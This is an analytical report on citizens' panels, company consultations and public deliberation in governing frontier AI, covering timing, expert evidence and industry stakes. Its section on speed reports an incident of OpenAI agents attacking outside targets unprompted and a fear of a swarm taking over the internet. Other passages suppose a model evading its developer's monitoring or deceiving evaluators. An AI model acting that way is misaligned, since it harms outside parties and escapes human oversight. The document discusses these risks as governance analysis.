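OpenAI kept its promise. It attended the meeting, sent the poll to some ChatGPT users as well, and wrote a reply that the Project printed in the report. It agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation. Otherwise it mainly listed work it was already doing, such as running a network of outside testers and giving grants to ten teams for experiments in public input. It also said it was committed to research and partnerships "aligned with the report's recommendations".

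OpenAI's reply contained no deadlines and did not address the six recommendations one by one, although OpenAI had promised no more than a response. The Environment Agency, by contrast, had addressed each of its panel's twelve recommendations. In Vrydagh and Caluwaerts's terms, OpenAI's reply is at most evidence of continuing influence.

### Public input into chatbots' rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for their behaviour. In 2023 it worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project on an alternative version. According to the project's *Alignment Assemblies*, a representative sample of a thousand Americans helped to write a constitution, and the partners trained a model on it. The partners asked the public which principles AI should follow, not what governments should require of its developers.

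When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle from this project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. One principle is a small result from a thousand people, but Anthropic itself identified the addition and its source, which is better evidence of influence than exists for most panels.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers by the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism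 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers at OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, which the company reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. It also published the data so outsiders can analyse the rankings. The adopted changes are stronger evidence of influence than the 2023 reply, because they revised rules that OpenAI had written before the exercise.

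Still, OpenAI controlled every step. Its staff chose the requests, interpreted the rankings and judged the proposals, and they did not show the final wording to participants. The company also warned that it was less likely to change the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy. If so, the public had more influence over the rules the company considered less important. This resembles the Spanish towns' preference for proposals that fitted existing policy.

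OpenAI reasonably defends keeping the final decision on the grounds that people who judge one answer at a time may not consider what would happen if millions of users got the same kind of answer. For instance, a rule that lets a chatbot write persuasive political messages may look harmless in a single conversation but could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. This is also an argument for giving participants more information and time, as a citizens' jury does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as an investment.

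### Company forums on AI agents

In 2023, Meta used one of its public consultations, called Community Forums, to ask about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. Meta ran it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose director, James Fishkin, also worked on the Texas energy polls.

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll for Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India met online to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing material, and some of them answered participants' questions.

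Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Like most of the older panels, they set conditions rather than ranking priorities.

The conditions concern ordinary use. Requiring approval for a payment protects a customer from an agent's mistake, but it would do little about an agent that evades its developer's monitoring.

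A Cohere executive said the discussions "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", and one from Meta praised the collaboration. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has an interest in promoting the forum, names no product or rule that a company changed as a result. Unlike the Texas utilities, which had used the same method, the technology companies didn't have to answer to a regulator for what they did with the results. More companies were due to join a second forum in 2026.

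### The Swiss assembly

The AI Center at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva in November 2025. A Swiss foundation helped fund it. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the method. The Center wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and free to attend for four days, and the organisers chose 40 in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political views.

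University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but the weighting reduced their share of the assembly to 38%.

On the first weekend the members heard from experts and two members of the national parliament, and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the second they chose the five issues they considered most important and wrote proposals for each, voting where they could not agree. They therefore set priorities among the issues, but the final 20 proposals are in no order of importance. They include:

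- a federal office for AI
- a label for work made by humans
- a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses
- an independent body to audit good practice
- a federal task force against cybercrime that AI makes worse

None of these deals directly with losing control of an advanced system, although the public was worried about it. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 81% for malicious use and 59% for job losses. The assembly asked in its preamble for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, and summed up its view as "good servant, bad master", but it did not turn this into a proposal that a legislator could put in a bill.

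The members may have thought Switzerland could do little about models that foreign companies develop. They may also have heard more about other subjects. On the first day, the main speaker, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, and Swiss initiatives.

Salathé's role raises a further problem. EPFL organised the deliberation, supplied the main expert and could gain from the advice, because one proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL among the possible recipients. Members gave EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but it is hard for newcomers to a subject to notice what a speaker has left out. The members might have backed research anyway, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted technology companies to do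 so.

The EPFL AI Center calls the proposals "a working basis" for academic, institutional and political debate. No ministry had commissioned them, so none had to respond. The same was true of the 1994 British panel on plant biotechnology, which had no traceable effect on policy.

### Written consultations by three governments

Governments have more often asked for written comments, which anyone can submit. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations on AI.

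| | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 | Australia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Powerful models that anyone can download | A national roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Time allowed | Five weeks | Nine days | Nine weeks |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of the 447 published) |
| What the government did | Mentioned the comments in its report | Published the final roadmap six days later | Published a reply linking comments to planned measures |

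The American consultation is the most relevant to severe risks, because a developer cannot take back a powerful model after releasing it for download. The consultation had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, which made it hard for a lay person to answer. The Colombian ministry published its draft only two days before its own consultation opened, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

Aaronson and Moreno placed each government on a seven-step scale that runs from informing the public to giving it the final decision. All three reached the third step, acknowledging the comments, but none reached the fourth, responding to them. The Colombian ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments carefully and used them to refine the roadmap, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes.

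Aaronson and Moreno's verdict on Australia seems too harsh. The government took written comments and held a town hall and 11 round tables. Five months after the consultation closed, it explained what it had heard and what it would do. After submissions called for specialist oversight, it set up a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards for AI. Aaronson and Moreno report this but do not count it as a change in policy, though another researcher could reasonably have counted it as partial uptake.

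The people who answer such calls are also a poor guide to public priorities. Like the people at the open meetings of "GM Nation?", they choose to take part, and many represent firms or professions with something at stake. A government therefore has good reason not to treat 326 comments as the public's view, but less excuse for not saying what it made of them.

### How much risk companies accept

AI companies currently decide for themselves how likely a catastrophe may be before they must hold a model back, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary practice. The median overall score was 18%.

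One criterion was whether the company sought outside guidance, including public input, on how much risk to accept. Almost every company scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on research and information from industry forums, not for asking the public.

The companies' written limits vary widely. xAI sets a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would tolerate. A panel could not calculate that probability for a particular model, but it could say what level it would accept and for what benefits, a question on which experts have no special authority.

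Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contain, so a company that consulted people elsewhere got no credit for it. This matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both asked the public about safety concerns or chatbots' behaviour by then. But neither company's framework included a process for asking the public how much catastrophic risk was acceptable. The scores do not cover the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

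### Official exercises and proposals since mid-2026

California has gone furthest in asking the public about AI policy. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened the state's online programme, Engaged California, to every resident, and in October he published a report on what they wanted from AI. According to the California Governor's Office's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants were keenest on three themes:

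- making AI companies answer for the harm they do
- limiting what AI's demand for resources does to people and the environment
- rules on the safe use of AI, including where people may use it

One participant wanted developers to test models for bias before releasing them, and another wanted companies to "open up their black box". These requests come closer to regulating developers than anything in the forum on AI agents. Because anyone could join, the themes show what interested participants, not how Californians in general would rank them.

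The Governor's Office says the recommendations will help guide policy and add to a framework that includes SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. That law was already in force when the statewide programme opened, so it is not evidence that the recommendations changed policy. A new law on liability for AI companies would be better evidence, provided its sponsors had not planned it beforehand.

In the European Union, a citizens' panel on the health of democracy finished its work on 21 November 2026. AI was one of its many topics, along with social media and civic education. AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports that about 150 people took part in the last session after three months of deliberation. The European Commission welcomed the recommendations and said they would feed into its work, but after two weeks it is too early to judge what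 the Commission will do with them.

In December 2025, the Irish parliament's joint committee on AI published 85 recommendations, including a citizens' assembly on "Artificial Intelligence Digitalisation and Technology", according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the call in June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, argued in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier Irish assemblies had "generated real momentum for action" and that AI would change every part of the economy.

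The government has so far chosen bodies other than an assembly. In October 2026, the prime minister, Micheál Martin, took plans for a committee of ministers on AI to the Cabinet (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026). The next day he announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). In early November, Geoghegan, whose party is in government, was still proposing an assembly.

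If Ireland does hold an assembly, the committee's title for it, which covers AI, digitalisation and technology, is too broad. The Danish Board of Technology considered a national environmental strategy too broad for a panel, and that is a narrower subject. An assembly with such a broad remit could easily spend its time on schools, jobs and online safety, the subjects Geoghegan mentions most, and never discuss the testing of frontier models.

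Campaigners want deliberation at the international level too. The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). The Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, wants to make citizens' deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. It launched a white paper in July 2026 and sent recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance. In September it held workshops in San Francisco, Washington and online to design a toolkit for local groups to run their own assemblies.

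## How speed and access to expertise differ for frontier AI

A panel on frontier AI would have less time than most earlier panels, because the models could change a good deal between its first meeting and its report. The companies whose conduct it had to judge would also hold much of the evidence it needed. Together, these problems limit what a government can sensibly ask of a panel, but they do not rule panels out.

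### Panels take months

The Danish Board of Technology spent about half a year preparing a consensus conference. Other national exercises have taken from three months to most of a year.

| Panel | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| French conference on GM crops | Government's promise, November 1997 | June 1998 | 7 months |
| South Australian juries on nuclear waste | Royal commission's report, May 2016 | November 2016 | 6 months |
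| South Korean panel on two reactors | Launch of the committee, July 2017 | October 2017 | 3 months |
| French climate convention | First session, October 2019 | June 2020 | 8 months, plus recruitment |

Even these times were too short for some of those involved, and the sponsor's response could take months more.

Leading AI companies can replace their best models within such a period. Anthropic presented Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. By 17 November OpenAI had released a rival, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the previous version, which it had planned to release in October. A panel would have had a few weeks to influence that release.

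Test scores have also risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That averages about 19 points every six months, the time a panel might take.

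Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, rose from 8% in Phan and colleagues' January 2025 paper to 74.2% for the same Anthropic model with access to tools. Neither test measures danger, but a panel advising on the supervision of AI agents in late 2025 would have had in mind systems that failed at 39 out of 40 freelance jobs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He also described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. A consensus conference commissioned on the day he published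 the essay would have reported about six months later, at the start of that range.

### Amodei's proposed wait

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would slow this process without a general pause, which he opposes. Under one provision, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a much more capable model to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer.

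The effect might be modest. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Anthropic has promised to try waiting for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. The company has also postponed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland estimates the effect of that six-week delay at two or three days.

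Of the four panels in the table, only the South Korean one would have fitted into 90 days, and only just. It would also have had to start before anyone had tested the new model. If evaluators took 30 days to run their tests, a panel would have 30 to 60 days left to hear the results, question the company and write its advice. This is feasible if organisers have already recruited the members and taught them the basics, because a citizens' jury's hearings last three to six days. A 14-day wait would give the panel a weekend at most.

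A standing panel would solve part of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans with two-year terms. Members would spend three months learning about AI before they started. They would select three "constitutions", or sets of principles for AI systems, from a pool that developers and others had drafted.

This council could respond much faster than a new panel. But experts from government and industry would compile its training material, so members would learn the subject partly from people they were supposed to check. Their knowledge would also become outdated. A member who took the course in January 2025 would have served until January 2027 with training based on models that scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam.

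### Decisions a panel could reach in time

| Decision | Time available | What a panel could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a model that is attacking other systems | Minutes to days | Set rules beforehand and review the response afterwards |
| Let a new model help to build the next one | 14 days at Anthropic; 60 to 90 days under Amodei's proposal | Advise, if the panel already exists and the wait is 60 days or more |
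| Release a new model to customers | Often weeks | Set general conditions beforehand |
| Write a law on testing or licensing | Many months | Complete a jury, a consensus conference or perhaps an assembly |

Legislation is the easiest of these decisions for a panel to inform in time, because legislatures are also slow. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, noted in September that the US Congress was unlikely to advance AI legislation before the midterm elections. According to the Transformer article on the three federal bills, most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect only after 18 months, so even a year-long assembly could report before they applied.

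Whether to slow AI development at all is a harder case. Supporters argue that a slowdown would give the public time to deliberate. In their July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that society may need the option to "buy time". Amodei made a similar point about "necessary public deliberations" in September. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, suggests that deliberation may itself slow decisions down "just enough".

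Slowing AI development would give people time to deliberate, but they can't use that time to decide whether to slow down, because somebody else must already have made that decision. A government could first impose a short delay that would be easy to lift, then ask a panel what should follow.

### Landemore's three speeds

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who later proposed the global assembly on AI's pace, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that the right approach would be a global process held in person if there were several years to spare. Because there may not be, she proposes three tiers of deliberation.

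| Tier | What happens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | AI systems ask their users what AI should and should never do, and combine the answers | A draft within months |
| Online deliberation | People from around the world discuss the draft with each other, with AI facilitators | Slower than the consultation, but still quick |
| Assemblies | Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, lead to a global assembly | Several years |

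Each tier could correct or replace the previous tier's results. If time ran out, the world would at least have the first draft. Landemore compares the final document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for ignoring.

The first tier is technically feasible. Landemore points out that in 2025 Anthropic's AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, in a single week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The users were not given evidence for and against licensing or a pause in training, or a month to think about it. Most of the time in a consensus conference goes to learning and argument, which a faster questionnaire doesn't shorten.

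Consulting more people does not by itself make a sample representative, although the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools for combining opinions overcome the poor representativeness of panels with tens or hundreds of members. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, about one person in eight worldwide, but those users are unlikely to resemble the rest of the population. Among them, the people who answer a chatbot's questions about AI policy will also differ from those who ignore them.

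Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She answers that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them rather than throwing them away. But American women waited from 1788 to 1920 for a constitutional right to vote. If AI develops as fast as she fears, companies and governments will act on the first draft long before anyone can correct it.

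The AI systems that combine the answers may also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with people in 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any society. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, warn that minority views are often under-represented in both the text models learn from and the summaries they write. A summary of a consultation on AI safety could therefore omit a small group's unusual but well-founded worry.

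Landemore suggests that several models could debate the draft, leaving a record of the positions they took and gave up. She concedes that a few companies would still control the models. Those companies would ask the public about their own regulation and then interpret the answers.

Landemore has raised this conflict of interest before. She and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed, in a piece published by Democracy Without Borders, adding a citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the board's appointed members with one. For the consultation, an outside body could write the questions and publish the answers without names, so others could check the summary with different models or by hand.

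### An assembly to reassure rivals

A month later, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, gave a different reason for public deliberation. They argue that companies and governments want to slow down but fear that their rivals will not. They see this as what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and takes the hare only if he doubts the others will stay.

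An example with invented numbers shows how much a company may need to trust its rival before it goes slowly. Suppose going slowly is worth 4 to the company if its rival also goes slowly and nothing if the rival races ahead, while racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does. If the chance that the rival will go slowly is *p*, going slowly is worth 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 75%. A company that was 60% sure its rival would go slowly would therefore race, although both would be better off if they both went slowly.

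Landemore and Tang think the answer is assurance, which needs both verification and a witness that every side trusts. Independent evaluators inside the companies could do the verification. But the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators alone cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents the world's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments.

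The argument depends on what each side thinks it would gain by racing. If racing against a slower rival is worth 5 instead of 3, a company does better by racing even when it is certain the rival will go slowly. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance doesn't help. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown, because racing might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely will see the payoffs differently.

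An assembly would not make verification easier either, since its members couldn't inspect a data centre themselves. It could set the thresholds that evaluators apply, which would answer one of the two objections to company-appointed evaluators, but Washington and Beijing would still have to believe the evaluators' findings.

Some researchers doubt that assemblies deserve so much attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises work, including Landemore's, that concentrates on random selection and deliberation. It recommends studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Joss's point about civil society partly supports this, since an assembly that disbands after its report needs others to keep pressing for its recommendations.

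### AI agents that speak for people

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have tested an even quicker method, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) suggest using it for technical subjects and for choices that depend on information that companies and governments cannot readily share.

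The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions among simulated people about how to govern swarms of AI agents. The participants agreed on a text at the first opportunity every time. Almost anyone can accept a vague enough policy, so the researchers switched to a task that forced the group to choose by dividing a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

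The measure of a person's influence was the similarity between the budget that person wanted and the one the group adopted. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group chose 30, 30, 20 and 20, the two budgets placed a tenth of the money differently, so the similarity was 90%.

Across 5,947 simulated discussions, people got closer to the budget they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or were based on Claude also had more influence. Organisers could give every agent the same model, message length and share of late turns. It would be harder to stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn, and those who knew that this worked would have an advantage.

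Then 746 real people tried three methods: joining the discussion themselves, having an agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, and the single system was the least popular. The agents closed 68% of the gap between the worst and best methods on satisfaction, and 82% on fairness.

These results overstate how well the agents could replace a panel. People who joined the discussion themselves talked to four AI agents rather than other citizens, so nobody compared the agents with a real jury. Participants also changed their views more when they took part themselves than when an agent, which can report only their current views, took part for them.

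Enríquez and colleagues would therefore use AI to summarise, translate and moderate discussions but leave deliberation to people. They call deliberation "inherently slow" and argue that compressing it would remove what makes it valuable. In the essay collection *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels also object to replacing real participation with simulations.

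Access to confidential information is the strongest reason to use agents, and also the most troubling. An agent could read a secret safety report and base its arguments on it, but the person it represented would have to trust its conclusion without seeing the evidence. This would require a great deal of trust if the agent's developer had also written the report.

### How citizens questioned economists in 2003

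The 2003 Danish conference on environmental economics showed that lay people can challenge experts on a difficult subject. Blok, who attended the four days of hearings, describes them in *Experts on public trial* (2007). The government had recently begun to rely on economists who put a price on environmental damage and compared that price with the cost of prevention. Nine of the 19 experts who appeared before the citizens were economists.

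Much of the argument concerned the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs for each year of delay. The choice of rate has a large effect over long periods. Damage of 1,000 kroner in 100 years counts in full at a rate of zero, but as only about 52 kroner today at 3% and about 3 kroner at 6%.

An environmental sociologist suggested setting the rate at zero, knowing that this would wreck the economists' calculations. To answer her, the economists had to discuss which rate was right, and it became obvious that they disagreed. The citizens recorded the disagreement in their report. They also asked economists to state uncertainties publicly and let other disciplines check their work, and they wanted politicians, not economists, to deal with the ethical questions. They concluded that the method could be useful if politicians and economists met these conditions.

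Blok thinks the sociologist and a natural scientist helped the citizens most, because both understood the technical details and could also question the values behind them. Speakers who discussed only ethics were easier to dismiss as vague. An AI panel therefore needs witnesses who know how developers test their models and disagree with the developers about the results. A philosopher and a company engineer who each kept to their own subject might never expose the assumptions that matter.

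Blok could not observe the citizens' private discussions, so he inferred who had influenced them from similarities between the experts' statements and the final report. Some passages matched the sociologist's presentation almost word for word, which is good evidence that she influenced them. The conference did not influence parliament much, though. Parliament's environmental policy group did not discuss the report, and Blok thinks this was partly because the government had already committed itself to the method.

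### Evidence from inside the companies

The Danish experts were arguing about a published method, so any economist could redo the calculation with another discount rate and show the citizens the difference. Nobody outside the company developing an unreleased AI model can check claims about it in this way, because the company has the model, the test results and most of the people who understand them.

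Companies publish long reports on their models, but as Amodei acknowledged in September, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took the remark as proof that a report can be long without being complete. A panel could not ask about a failed test it had never heard of.

Amodei wants to deal with this by giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some, and his proposed law would require other frontier companies to do the same. The evaluators' evidence would be much more useful to a panel than a company's own summary, but their independence is already in dispute. Hendrix reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the evaluation group METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Sacks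 opposes the regulation that Amodei wants, so he has his own reasons to attack the evaluators, but citizens would hear the same accusation from any company that disliked the results.

The Danish practice of letting citizens choose their experts could help. A panel could name some of the evaluators who get access, perhaps one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and one who does not. If both reported that a model had tried to avoid its developer's monitoring, it would be hard to argue that the finding was biased.

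Specialists also disagree far more about AI than the economists did about discount rates. Amodei thinks people can make the risks "very small" without stopping development if they make the right choices. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible. Häggström also wants to stop, while Sacks sees caution mainly as good business for companies that face lawsuits.

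Citizens can't work out whether Lifland or Amodei is right, but they don't need to know programming to find out what each claim depends on. A juror could ask Lifland how much of the two-month delay would remain if the wait covered only major new models, and ask Amodei who decides that a model is "significantly" more capable.

Dangerous details, such as how a model helped someone design a pathogen, are harder to handle because a consensus conference should not explain them in its public hearings. A panel usually would not need them. It could learn that several evaluators had seen the model give a novice serious help, and ask how confident they were, without hearing the instructions. But if the evaluators disagreed about the instructions, members would have to take one side's word or hear the evidence in private, which would make it harder for the public to judge the panel's advice.

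### Limits beforehand and review afterwards

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes a division of labour that avoids many of these problems. Citizens would decide beforehand what society values, how much risk it will bear and what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would diagnose an incident, because diagnosis is urgent, needs technical knowledge and may involve dangerous information. Officials would respond within the limits the citizens set. A panel would later review whether everyone acted legitimately.

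Decisions about acceptable risk need to involve people other than the developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected him to make that choice, and that most people would refuse the trade. She cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. A panel could discuss a question the poll doesn't answer, such as how much harm people would accept in exchange for a cure for cancer.

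Legislation along Amodei's lines would let the government block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", but somebody has to define "unacceptable", and a panel could do that. A limit set early is harder to weaken, because if officials define it after seeing the model, the company will press them to be lenient about a product it has already paid for.

Such a limit can also make some expert disagreements irrelevant. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe from a new model at 1% and another puts it at 20%. If citizens have set the limit at 0.1%, both estimates exceed it, and the government can block the model without deciding who is right. If the limit is 5%, the decision depends on which evaluator the government believes. A panel could also decide in advance whether officials should use the higher estimate when experts disagree.

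Emergency powers could work the same way. A panel might let officials cut a model's access to the internet for three days without the company's consent, and require a court's approval for anything longer. Citizens could take months to consider the rule, and officials could then apply it within minutes in an emergency.

The proposal is weakest where it separates values from diagnosis. The discount rate depends on both facts and values, though many experts at the 2003 conference spoke as if economists supplied the facts and politicians the values. AI tests also mix the two. An evaluator who decides that a model "tried to deceive" its developers, or that three failures in a thousand runs are too few to matter, has already made part of the value judgment. A panel reviewing an incident should therefore be able to question the evaluators about such choices, even if it took no part in the diagnosis.

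Review also depends on records the company holds. Amodei would make companies disclose serious incidents publicly, so a panel would learn that something had happened. The panel would also need the internal messages and test logs from the time to judge how the company responded, and companies have good reason not to keep them unless the law requires it.

Limits set by one panel can go out of date before the next one meets. Citizens who set rules in 2025 for agents that failed at nearly every freelance job might have allowed them to work unsupervised. An expiry date would force the government to ask again, but even a year may be too long. It would be better to reconvene the panel when the models change, such as when one scores above an agreed level on a test of how well it can attack computer systems. The old limits could stay in force while the panel met, and any model above that level could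 be held back until the panel decided.

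## How commercial and national stakes differ for frontier AI

A panel with enough time and good evidence can still fail if an industry persuades the government to disregard the panel's advice, as drinks companies in New South Wales reportedly did in 2001. Frontier AI developers have far more money at stake, and governments fear falling behind other countries. But some AI companies have asked for binding rules, whereas the drinks companies opposed such rules.

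### The jury on drink containers

Under a deposit scheme, people pay a few cents extra for a drink and get the money back when they return the container. In late 2000 the New South Wales environment minister, Bob Debus, commissioned Stuart White of the University of Technology Sydney to review the idea independently. White (2001) reports in *Independent Review of Container Deposit Legislation in New South Wales* that his team invited 2,000 randomly selected households to join a citizens' jury without naming the subject. The team chose 16 of the 143 volunteers, and 11 completed the three-day hearing in February 2001.

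The 11 jurors unanimously backed deposits of 5 to 10 cents, on conditions that included easy access to collection points and a role for industry in designing the system. An independent evaluator found that the jurors had leaned towards deposits beforehand, and that discussion strengthened and qualified their support. The review also polled 400 other people by telephone, whose support fell from 71% to 59% after they read a balanced summary of the arguments.

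Industry groups resisted the jury from early on. Hendriks (2002), in *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups*, writes that they saw the whole review as a conspiracy against their interests. They called the jury pointless, saying their own market surveys already measured public opinion. But a 1997 survey by the Beverage Industry Environment Council had found 77% support for refundable levies. The groups lobbied Debus and the premier, Bob Carr, and withdrew a week before the hearing.

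White attributes the withdrawal to a dispute over a telephone poll question about refillable containers. His team dropped the question, but the groups did not return. Hendriks, who managed the review's research on public opinion, considers the withdrawal strategic. Both accounts come from people who ran the review.

There is little evidence that Carr made the promise. Goodin and Dryzek write that he "allegedly" guaranteed not to respond to the jury, and their only source is Hendriks's doctoral thesis. The Australian National University has restricted access to the thesis until November 2033, so few people can check the claim. In her 2002 article, Hendriks mentions the lobbying but no promise, and says the state remained committed to the review. Both accounts could be true, since Carr could have let the review finish after deciding to ignore it.

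Earlier bargains make the promise more plausible. In The Conversation's *Spin the bottle*, White writes that the industry had paid for anti-litter campaigns since the late 1970s on the "explicit understanding" that state governments would not introduce deposits. But he mentions a legal obstacle that could have discouraged Carr even without a promise. Coca-Cola Amatil used a law on free trade between Australian states to challenge the Northern Territory's deposit scheme, which did not get an exemption from that law until August 2013.

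A later New South Wales government adopted deposits, the jury's main proposal, but 15 years late and probably for other reasons. Hendriks titled her chapter on the case "Deliberation Wasted" in *The Politics of Public Deliberation*. According to a speech in the NSW Parliament, the 2016 bill provided for a 10-cent refund, and the government largely copied the existing schemes in South Australia and the Northern Territory.

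### How an industry gets around a panel

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups often defeat large ones when each member of the small group has much more at stake. In an invented example, a deposit law costs each of four companies $50 million a year and is worth $40 a year to each of 6 million residents. The residents gain $240 million in total and the companies lose $200 million, so the law is worth having. But each company has reason to spend millions fighting it, while few residents would write a letter supporting it for $40.

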